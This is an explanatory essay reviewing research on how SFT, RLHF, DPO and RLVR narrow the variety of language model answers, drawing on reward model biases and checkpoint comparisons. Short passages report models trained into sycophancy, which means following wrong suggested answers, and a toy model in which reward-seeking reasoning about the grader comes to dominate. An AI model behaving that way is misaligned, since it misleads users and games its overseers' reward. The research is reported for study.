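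Einhorn tested the idea on a tiny transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting, the best strategy under the chosen rewards. The modified update kept a mixture, but results varied between trials and seemed to drift slowly towards random play. Because PPO collapsed onto the best strategy, the test did not show it discarding an equally good one. Turner, who wrote most of the post, added in a footnote that later evidence had made RLHF seem less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

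### Bad luck with risky strategies

Learning from one's own choices could also favour safe strategies over risky ones with the same average reward. Denrell and March described such a bias in people and organisations in 2001 and named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. A learner who has a bad first experience with an option stops trying it and never discovers that it was bad luck, while a lucky first experience leads to more tries, which correct the overestimate. Underestimates therefore persist, and options with variable results produce more of them.

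Suppose the reframing earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half, while the list always earns 0.5. An unlucky streak can make the reframing rare, leaving it few chances to recover, and a lucky streak can make it dominant. In this simple case, the lock-in does not consistently favour the safe option. A policy gradient does not keep an estimate of each option's value, and with the true average as its baseline, the reframing's advantage is +0.5 or −0.5 equally often, so the expected change in its logit is zero.

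RLHF also removes one source of risk, disagreement among raters, before reinforcement learning begins. Because the reward model uses a single scale for all raters, a reframing that half of users would love and half would hate gets the same middling score each time. The reframing is risky for the policy only if some wordings score much better than others. Denrell and March's work is about a different kind of learner, so it can't be used to determine whether RLHF makes a model cautious.

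### How unrewarded traits spread

Caution could also spread without any direct reward for it, if cautious answers tend to be good in some other way. The arithmetic comes from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in a response, such as 1 if it hedges and 0 if it does not, and let T be the policy's average of s. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. The new average is the old policy's average of ω·s. Because the new probabilities add up to one, ω itself averages 1, and subtracting the old average of s leaves

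ΔT = average(ω·s) − average(ω) · average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to gain probability. In the first bakery update, the list was the only response that hedged. Its probability rose from 0.600 to 0.614, so the probability of hedging rose by 0.014, even though the recommendation received the same reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer derive this formula for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). It is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. The full equation has another term for traits whose score for the same response changes during the update, as the score of an internal model feature might. That term is zero here because whether a response is hedged doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it.

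In their main experiment, on sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a reward only for correct answers. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the condition. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether its answer changed when the suggestion did.

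By the end of training, one of the three runs at 50% followed almost every wrong suggestion, as did two of the three at 75% and two of the three at 90%. The final effect was close to zero at 10%, at 25% and in the control condition. The control runs had learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of questions without a suggestion correctly. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over training matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016 on average.

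The close match confirms that the sampling method works, but the equation is an identity and would hold whatever caused the change. Soubki and colleagues describe it as an accounting tool that cannot forecast a run. The pattern across conditions is better evidence about causes. The example question has four options, so copying the suggestion beats random guessing only if suggestions are right more than 25% of the time. Sycophancy appeared only in conditions where they were. The model seems to have learned a shortcut that earned high reward before it could do the arithmetic. Runs in the same condition also differed, which suggests that early chance events mattered.

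Hedging could spread in the same way if hedged answers were more often accurate or complete. Finding out whether they are would require examining the preference data, which the equation takes as given.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

A model trains on many prompts at once, so a strategy that works for most of them is reinforced by most of the updates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Its example is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what the grader will reward.

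An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, shows how this can happen in a toy model. In each environment, the policy either reasons about the reward or uses a skill specific to that environment. Practice improves both approaches, and improvement in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it becomes the dominant approach once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes. The post describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic. One commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort of learning a skill, and another objected that a general skill need not involve thinking about reward, since arithmetic is general too.

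The same reasoning may help to explain why advice becomes generic. Suppose a model gets 100 requests for advice on different subjects, and for each one a list has a probability of 0.60 and scores 0.02 above average. If the model's tendency to write lists depended on one shared parameter, the total push on that parameter would be 100 × 0.60 × 0.02, or 1.2. A reframing that suits only the bakery question, with a probability of 0.10 and a score 0.5 above average, would get a push of 0.05. The push toward lists is 24 times as large, even though a list's advantage on each prompt is much smaller. These numbers are invented, and real models can learn to answer different prompts differently, which would reduce the effect. Huang and colleagues' analysis of reasoning similarly implies that a correct but difficult, specialised solution can lose probability to a more widely usable one.

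### From toy models to language models

Geodesic says its simulations "definitely aren't proof" that language models behave the same way. The simulations cover one task with three possible actions, and the strength of the feedback depends on the softmax formula. The feedback could be weaker or stronger in a model with thousands of strategies and shared parameters.

Some experiments with real models show that starting points and chance matter. According to Geodesic, Barzdukas and colleagues used SFT to build models that mixed several patterns of reasoning, and reinforcement learning then changed the mixture much as the toy model predicts. But they had put those patterns there on purpose, and patterns that arise naturally might be harder to separate.

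Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran GRPO 60 times from the same version of Qwen3.5-2B, with the same prompts in the same order. The reward was the model's own rating of its answers, from 0 to 9. The runs produced very different personalities, including one that professed love for the universe and one that spoke as a Party loyalist. Half the runs used one wording of the rating request and half used another, but runs with the same wording also diverged. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project. RLHF would probably produce less divergence, because a reward model usually stays fixed, whereas each model's standards here could change along with its answers.

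Geodesic proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would use SFT to give a model a harmless habit that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling software bugs "goblins". They would vary how often the habit appears before reinforcement learning and measure how often it appears afterward. If the rich-get-richer account is right, a habit that starts in most responses should spread, and one that starts in only a few should fade.

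## What raters and reward models favour

Training amplifies differences in reward, so even a mild preference among raters for familiar or safe answers could have a large effect on the trained model. Several research groups have looked for such preferences in raters' choices and in reward models' scores.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, named after a prompting method that they propose as a remedy, argue that raters have a typicality bias. That is, when two answers are equally correct, raters tend to prefer the more familiar text. The idea comes from psychology, where studies have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives a response, and they write the reward as

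r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the response's real usefulness and α is the weight that raters put on typicality.

The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The main analysis used 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. A Bradley-Terry regression predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating from each response's average log probability per token under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM-4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had a predicted chance of being rated more helpful 17 to 19 percentage points higher than a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival. On all 28,283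 pairs, with an adjustment for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^((r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y))/β) = π_ref(y)^γ · e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

because e^((α/β) log π_ref) is the same as π_ref^(α/β). Without the bias, equally useful answers keep their starting proportions. With it, γ is above 1, so the likelier answers gain and the rarer ones lose, much as they do when a user lowers the sampling temperature. In the bakery example, α = 0.57 and β = 1 turn proportions of 60/30/10 into about 72/24/4, and the effective number of strategies falls from 2.5 to 2.0. At β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the list takes 99%.

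These figures probably exaggerate the effect. The regression uses the average log probability per token, while the derivation requires the log probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, the total is 200 times the average, so the same fitted effect implies an α of about 0.003. Then γ is 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.3 at β = 0.01, and it reaches 3.9 only at β = 0.001. Using the total also favours short answers, which could help a brief recommendation against a long list. The exponent is also exact only if the policy starts from the base model used to measure typicality, whereas RLHF usually starts from an SFT model.

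### Is familiar text simply better?

Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer, more complete or closer to the question. The better response will often also be more probable under a base model. For example, a base model gives a low probability to an answer that turns to gibberish halfway through, and unbiased raters would also find that answer unhelpful. The estimate of α therefore mixes raters' preference for familiar text with their ordinary judgements of quality, even when responses are matched on correctness.

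Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models assigned a higher likelihood to the preferred response in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result because these pairs were not matched even on correctness. The preferences in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

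If likely text is actually better, r_true contains the same typicality term and the optimal policy narrows just as much, but correcting for typicality would then make the answers worse. A cleaner test would keep an answer's content fixed and vary only how familiar the wording is.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven feedback datasets without choosing in advance which features to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into a small number of interpretable features, on the differences between paired responses. They then estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, recommending off-the-beaten-path options lowered the win rate by 7 percentage points. This fits a typicality bias, though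 obscure recommendations may also be less useful to most people.

### Averaging over divided raters

A reward that averages raters' scores can favour a safe answer that everyone finds acceptable over a direct one that most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters score the direct recommendation 1 and the rest score it 0, while everyone scores the list 0.7. The recommendation averages 0.6 and loses to the list. The caution comes from the reward, because the optimiser is risk-neutral and would choose the recommendation if 75% of raters liked it.

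But reward models usually learn from comparisons, which don't record how strongly a rater feels. If each rater picks the answer they score higher, the recommendation beats the list 60–40, and a reward model trained on that pair alone would score the recommendation higher. The safe answer can still win once the data include other options. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that combining raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

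Say everyone gives the reframing 0.5, and the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons.

| Option | Wins against recommendation | Wins against list | Wins against reframing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Recommendation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reframing | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results scores the list about 0.3 above the recommendation, even though the recommendation wins direct comparisons between the two. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the list over the recommendation by about 21.

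The outcome depends on which alternatives the raters saw. If a rude reply that everyone ranks last replaces the reframing, the recommendation wins 80% of its comparisons on average and the list wins 70%. In this example, averaging favours the safe list only when the raters who dislike the bold recommendation also prefer another alternative to it.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty and colleagues, gives an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward. More data would not help, because the reward model would still give each response one score for all raters. This limit does not by itself make a model cautious, since a reward model that favoured a majority's preference for bolder answers would also misrepresent the other raters. It also differs from preference collapse, in which optimisation exaggerates a majority preference that the reward model has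 captured correctly.

Human raters do not consistently prefer non-committal answers. In PRISM, Movva and colleagues found that asserting definitive opinions lowered a response's win rate by 8 points, but declining to give opinions on controversial topics lowered it by 14. On Reddit, giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised the win rate by 8 points. In Community Alignment, making the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point, while emphasising actionable steps over advice about mindset raised it by 17.

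### Length, lists and vagueness

Formatting has a clearer effect. On LMArena, a public site where users compare two models' answers, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points after controlling for length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair had a list structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a list by about 600.

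Answers with lists in such data may also have better content. To isolate the formatting, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to add more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. They did this for length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. They also took the majority view of three human judges. The models they tested favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

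For lists, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of questions, so they had mostly learned something people like. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on more than half. One vague answer was that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". The specific version was that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A reward that favours vague answers directly pushes a language model towards generic text. However, most of the questions in the vagueness test were about research on language processing, and the effect may be different for personal advice.

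The five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Reward models can therefore add preferences that their raters do not share.

Reward models favour long answers less consistently than they used to. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times as many words. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

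Researchers still treat formatting as a source of error. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from LMArena votes in which users preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. The measure subtracts how likely the same text is under other models, which removes much of what makes a response typical, so it does not test for typicality bias.

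### Expressed uncertainty

On factual questions, most evidence suggests that raters disfavour hedging, so their preferences don't readily explain why RLHF would make answers more cautious. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases such as "I'm not sure". These appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. Raters also chose plain text 9% more often than text with emphatic phrases like "I'm certain".

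The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested penalised hedging much more heavily than raters did. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged statements implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The comparison with raters' actual choices is rough, since one-line answers about capitals leave little else to judge, but those choices were never close to that lopsided.

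That reward model is the same DeBERTa model that later preferred padded mathematics answers, but newer reward models also penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers from four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. All five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than not. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it by an average of 22.6%. Three of the five models come from a single developer's training pipeline, so the five results are not fully independent.

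Raters differ widely in how they judge refusals. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points on LMArena. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, raters penalised expressions of uncertainty and deflection by 14 points, but they penalised going along with violent or illegal requests by the same amount. Developers often mix such datasets, so one reward model can learn from contradictory signals. Finding out whether trained models refuse or hedge more requires measuring the models themselves.

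A balanced list of considerations can avoid all these penalties without recommending anything. It has the structure raters like, and each point can be stated plainly, without phrases like "I'm not sure". A reward that penalises hedged facts could therefore still favour cautious advice, and a search for hedging phrases would not detect it.

### From preference data to a trained policy

Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with raters' choices and may not cause them. The features can still help predict what a reward model learns, because it can learn from a correlation whether or not it is causal. Predicting how the policy will change is harder. A trait can spread in reinforcement learning only if the policy's own responses vary in it, and preference datasets usually contain responses from other models, which may vary in different ways. The data also cannot show whether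 raters prefer a trait that never differs within a pair. If both responses to every request for advice were lists, the choices would contain no information about whether people like lists.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether an attempt to remove a bias from a reward model succeeded, shifted the pressure onto another bias, or made the policy worse. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. Telling these outcomes apart requires responses from the trained policy, and none of the 30 corrections they surveyed was published with enough evidence to do so.

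Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using one of the reward models that had penalised hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues. With the ordinary reward, neither the policy's expressed confidence nor its accuracy changed. Adding a penalty for length made the responses shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. This was one small model with four runs per setting. Still, the reward model's bias against hedging was present in both settings and did not predict how the policy's confidence would change.

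## Before-and-after comparisons of training stages

A reward model's biases poorly predict what the trained policy will do, so several groups have measured the policies directly. Some developers release a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. Researchers can then sample answers to the same prompts from every checkpoint and see at which stage variety falls. But neighbouring checkpoints often differ in their training data as well as the training method, and sometimes also in the way the model receives its prompts.

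### PPO after SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the later stages of an ordinary RLHF pipeline. They used SFT on about 120,000 posts and summaries to teach LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They then ran PPO with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the SFT model and 16 from the RLHF model at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

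The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT ones, measured by both word sequences and embedding distance. Another measure, which uses a classifier to check whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. That result may be weak evidence about variety, since accurate summaries of one post should rarely contradict each other. The same trends appeared in five sizes of OPT, another family of models.

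Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. By this measure, the RLHF model's output was only slightly more uniform than the SFT model's. They read this as evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever the input, which is part of what makes answers generic.

One experiment used the reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries for each post, to test whether the reward model alone was responsible for the loss of variety. The summaries it picked for different posts were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries in wording and embedding distance. They also did better than the RLHF summaries when GPT-4 compared each with a human-written reference. So a preference for high-scoring summaries did not by itself make the output more uniform across posts. PPO may have moved the model further than a choice among 16 samples can. The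 experiment also did not measure variety among repeated summaries of the same post, where most of the loss occurred.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the training with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher penalties gave less varied and generally worse summaries of each post. This also conflicts with the theory, in which a larger β should preserve more of the SFT model's variety. Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation. The runs with strong penalties were probably far from the optimum, so the formula for the optimal policy would describe them poorly.

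The loss of variety did not appear in Kirk and colleagues' early tests on models that follow general instructions, where they saw no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They suspect the problem lies in the measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, because RLHF models tend to write longer answers.

A comparison that starts from the SFT model cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured every step of a pipeline in a controlled set-up. They separated variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. So a model can become more certain of each word at one stage and stop giving some kinds of answer at another.

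### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a base model and 12 models trained from it. The Think and Instruct lines each went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They learned to do this from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources. Six further models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

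The study covered 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues removed the visible reasoning and measured only the final answers. On average across the tasks, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's embedding distance at SFT and 4% at DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning, ending with 38%. The Instruct line lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same three stages, ending with 34%. The RL-Zero models kept 93%. All percentages are shares of the base model's diversity.

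The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the embedding distances for four of them:

| Task | Base | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
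| Conversations about values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |

For news summaries, DPO caused more of the Instruct line's loss of diversity than SFT did. For conversations about values, the task closest to the bakery question, SFT caused about 84% of the loss. On school mathematics, DPO made the Instruct model's answers more varied, but the reinforcement learning stage then removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

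Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns to the training data. Two related teacher models write in a limited range of ways, so a model that imitates them learns that range. The Instruct line supports this explanation because its SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT. On news summaries, this further SFT on broader data raised the embedding distance from 0.090 to 0.282, so SFT can widen a model's output as well as narrow it. The 38% figure for the Instruct line combines a steep loss with a partial recovery, and does not show how the broader data would have affected the base model.

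The two datasets differ in more than their number of sources, since the Instruct examples contain no reasoning and include calls to software tools. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) provides more direct support for the role of data. It varied the sources of machine-written training data and found that fine-tuning on data from diverse sources helped preserve the breadth of the model's output.

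### What the Olmo 3 results leave out

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage used RLVR without a KL penalty, so the study does not cover policy-gradient training on human preferences. The stage closest to RLHF is DPO, which does not use a policy gradient, and a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs for the Instruct line. The small changes in the last stage therefore do not rule out PPO with a reward model as a cause of collapse.

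The 93% for RL-Zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those models stayed varied partly by changing little. They solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Their stories won about half of the comparisons with the base model's stories.

On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models kept at least 97% of the base model's embedding distance, while the other three kept 49% to 56%. The final Think model kept 46%. Reinforcement learning alone, without imitation of chosen answers or preference data, can thus remove nearly as much variety on open-ended prompts as the whole Think pipeline. The three models that narrowed had trained on code, instruction following and general tasks. But another model trained on code, from a later release and with more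 training steps, kept 98%, so the type of reward does not fully explain the narrowing.

### PPO and DPO from the same starting point

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure the branching factor of checkpoints from an openly released RLHF pipeline, including both PPO and DPO checkpoints. The branching factor is e raised to the average entropy per token, or the effective number of next tokens the model chooses among.

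On a story-writing task, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO each then reduced it to 2.17, so SFT accounted for about 90% of the total fall. PPO's updates from sampled answers reduced the branching factor no more than DPO did.

This comparison covers one pipeline and one task, and Yang and colleagues treat it as a case study, not a ranking of methods. Like any entropy over tokens, the branching factor mostly reflects wording, so PPO and DPO could have removed different numbers of plots and still ended at the same value. Together with the results from Kirk and colleagues, the finding suggests that PPO narrows an SFT model, but not necessarily more than another preference-training method would.

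An iterative form of DPO, which collects new preferences on the model's latest answers and updates the reference policy during training, narrowed the model less than ordinary DPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on fresh answers exposes the model to possibilities it had neglected. But PPO also trains on fresh answers, and it narrowed the model as much as ordinary DPO. If the difference is real, the updated reference policy or the new preference data is a more likely cause.

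Yang and colleagues also measured OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

A different measure gives a similar result for the smaller model. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) feed ten responses to the same prompt, one after another, into a separate base model. If the responses share a pattern, that model predicts the later ones more easily. The score is how unpredictable the last response still is, in bits per byte, multiplied by a coherence term that stops gibberish from counting as variety. On 150 general instructions, the score fell from 0.481 for the OLMo 2 base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR, so about three quarters of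 the loss came at SFT. On 39 prompts that invite varied answers, SFT caused about 63% of the loss and DPO most of the rest.

This method can detect a shared template that embedding distance misses, because the reader model picks up any regularity it can learn. However, Khoriaty and colleagues cut off every response at 100 tokens or earlier, so the scores mostly reflect how answers begin. Two essays with similar openings but opposite conclusions would look more similar than they are.

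### Removed errors and lost answers

Some of the missing variety consisted of errors and digressions, which training is meant to remove. In their work on Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues cite *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) for the objection that the loss of variety is just quality control.

To separate real narrowing from the removal of errors, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks on which a program can check the answers. They calculated the average embedding distance over all 16 answers, then over only the correct ones. For example, if the distance fell from 0.35 in the base model to 0.15 in the trained model over all answers, but from 0.25 to 0.15 over the correct ones, then 0.10 of the 0.20 total fall would be real narrowing and the other 0.10 would come from removing errors.

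The real narrowing made up 83% of the fall on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements, and 57% to 64% on mathematics. It made up 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, both of which are programming tests. The HumanEval figure depends on the measure, since the Think model's correct solutions looked much more uniform when Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the programs instead of their embeddings.

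The objection is therefore right about some tasks and mostly wrong about others. The method cannot test it on stories or advice, because no program can grade them. For stories, the effective number of distinct outputs fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The stories became both better and more formulaic, but nobody has measured how many good plots disappeared.

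Preference training might even increase the number of different good answers a model gives. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs. This can happen even when a model's answers become more alike overall. For example, if a base model gives 4 good answers of 3 kinds in 16 attempts, and a trained model gives 15 good answers of 4 kinds, two random answers from the trained model are more likely to match, but a user who reads all 16 finds 4 kinds of good answer instead of 3.

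The Olmo 3 data show the opposite on tasks with checkable answers. The base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16, which amounted to 1.7 effective kinds. The Think and Instruct models had 1.3 to 1.6 on most tasks, although they gave more correct answers and so had more chances to show variety. The differences are small because even the base model's correct answers were mostly of one kind.

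A trained model can also put into one answer what used to take several. Overton pluralism, the idea in Lake, Choi and Durrett's title, means presenting the range of reasonable views within one response. A base model might tell one would-be baker to resign and another to stay, while the trained model gives both of them a list with the arguments for each choice. The embedding distance between answers falls, although the arguments are all still there. Neither baker gets a direct recommendation, however. That loss still counts as strategy collapse, and it matters to a user who wanted a decision.

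### The effect of the prompt format

Post-trained models usually receive their prompts in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer starts. Base models often receive the bare prompt. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Price of Format* that these templates themselves cause diversity to collapse.

Differences in prompt format complicate comparisons between base and SFT models. Khoriaty and colleagues gave the OLMo 2 base model plain prompts but used the chat template for the other three checkpoints, so some of the large drop at SFT could come from the template. The template doesn't explain the later drops, because the format stayed the same. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) treats the base model only as a reference and compares the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3,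 which all use one format. The two families' answers kept growing more similar in meaning during preference training. This differs from narrowing within a single model, since two models could each stay varied while becoming more like each other.

Yang and colleagues had Llama-3-70B, a base model, write answers while a smaller post-trained model supplied a single word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly after them. The researchers suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which the base model already has a narrow set of continuations. A template could work similarly, because the model learned during SFT what kind of answer follows it. If so, the template triggers the narrowing, but the model learned that response in training.

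Visible reasoning is another part of the format that might restrict answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving the Think models an empty reasoning section, which made them answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights.

The paper's figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Turning off reasoning raised the final Think model's embedding distance on Reddit summaries from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. The quality of the news summaries fell sharply, so some of the regained variety probably came from bad summaries. On conversations about values, the distance barely moved, from 0.091 to 0.102. For questions like the bakery one, turning off reasoning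 would probably not bring back the missing kinds of answer.

### Why the studies blame different stages

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced the variety of outputs. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage, Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in story generation at DPO, and Dang and colleagues blamed SFT for lower variety in reasoning, where it raised accuracy on one attempt but lowered pass@k. Yang and colleagues and Khoriaty and colleagues mostly found the largest loss at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss more to the composition of the data than to any stage.

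Much of this disagreement comes from where each comparison starts. A study that starts with an SFT model can attribute a loss only to later stages. The order of training also matters, because a stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages left. In Olmo 3, DPO reduced diversity by 4 percentage points in the Think line and 23 in the Instruct line, but the Think model had much less diversity left after SFT. As a share of that remaining diversity, the losses were about 11% and 37%, which is still a large gap but proportionally smaller than the one in percentage points.

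How much diversity each training stage removes also depends on the task. Preference training made summaries much less diverse, both with PPO in the work by Kirk and colleagues and with DPO in the Instruct line. For conversations about values and for stories, most of the loss had already happened at SFT. The story result was measured by embedding distance in Olmo 3 and by branching factor in the pipeline that Yang and colleagues studied.

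For assistants that go through the full sequence, SFT is usually the largest source of narrowing, and preference training usually adds to it. There is little evidence that the policy gradient in particular causes narrowing. Only Yang and colleagues compared PPO with DPO from the same SFT model, and they found no difference. A stronger test would train models with both methods on the same human comparisons until they reached the same reward, and would count response strategies instead of tokens. None of these studies counted refusals or hedges, so they show that answers became more alike but not that they became more cautious.

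## Reasoning experiments with machine-checked rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) offers a cleaner test of policy-gradient training, because a program checks each answer and raters' preferences don't affect the reward. If a model still narrows, the cause must be the training algorithm, the starting model or the fact that the reward scores all correct answers equally. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) notes that such rewards do not distinguish one correct solution from another, so they do nothing to preserve a rare correct method. The test is not perfectly clean, because many runs also reward or penalise formatting.

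### Falling entropy

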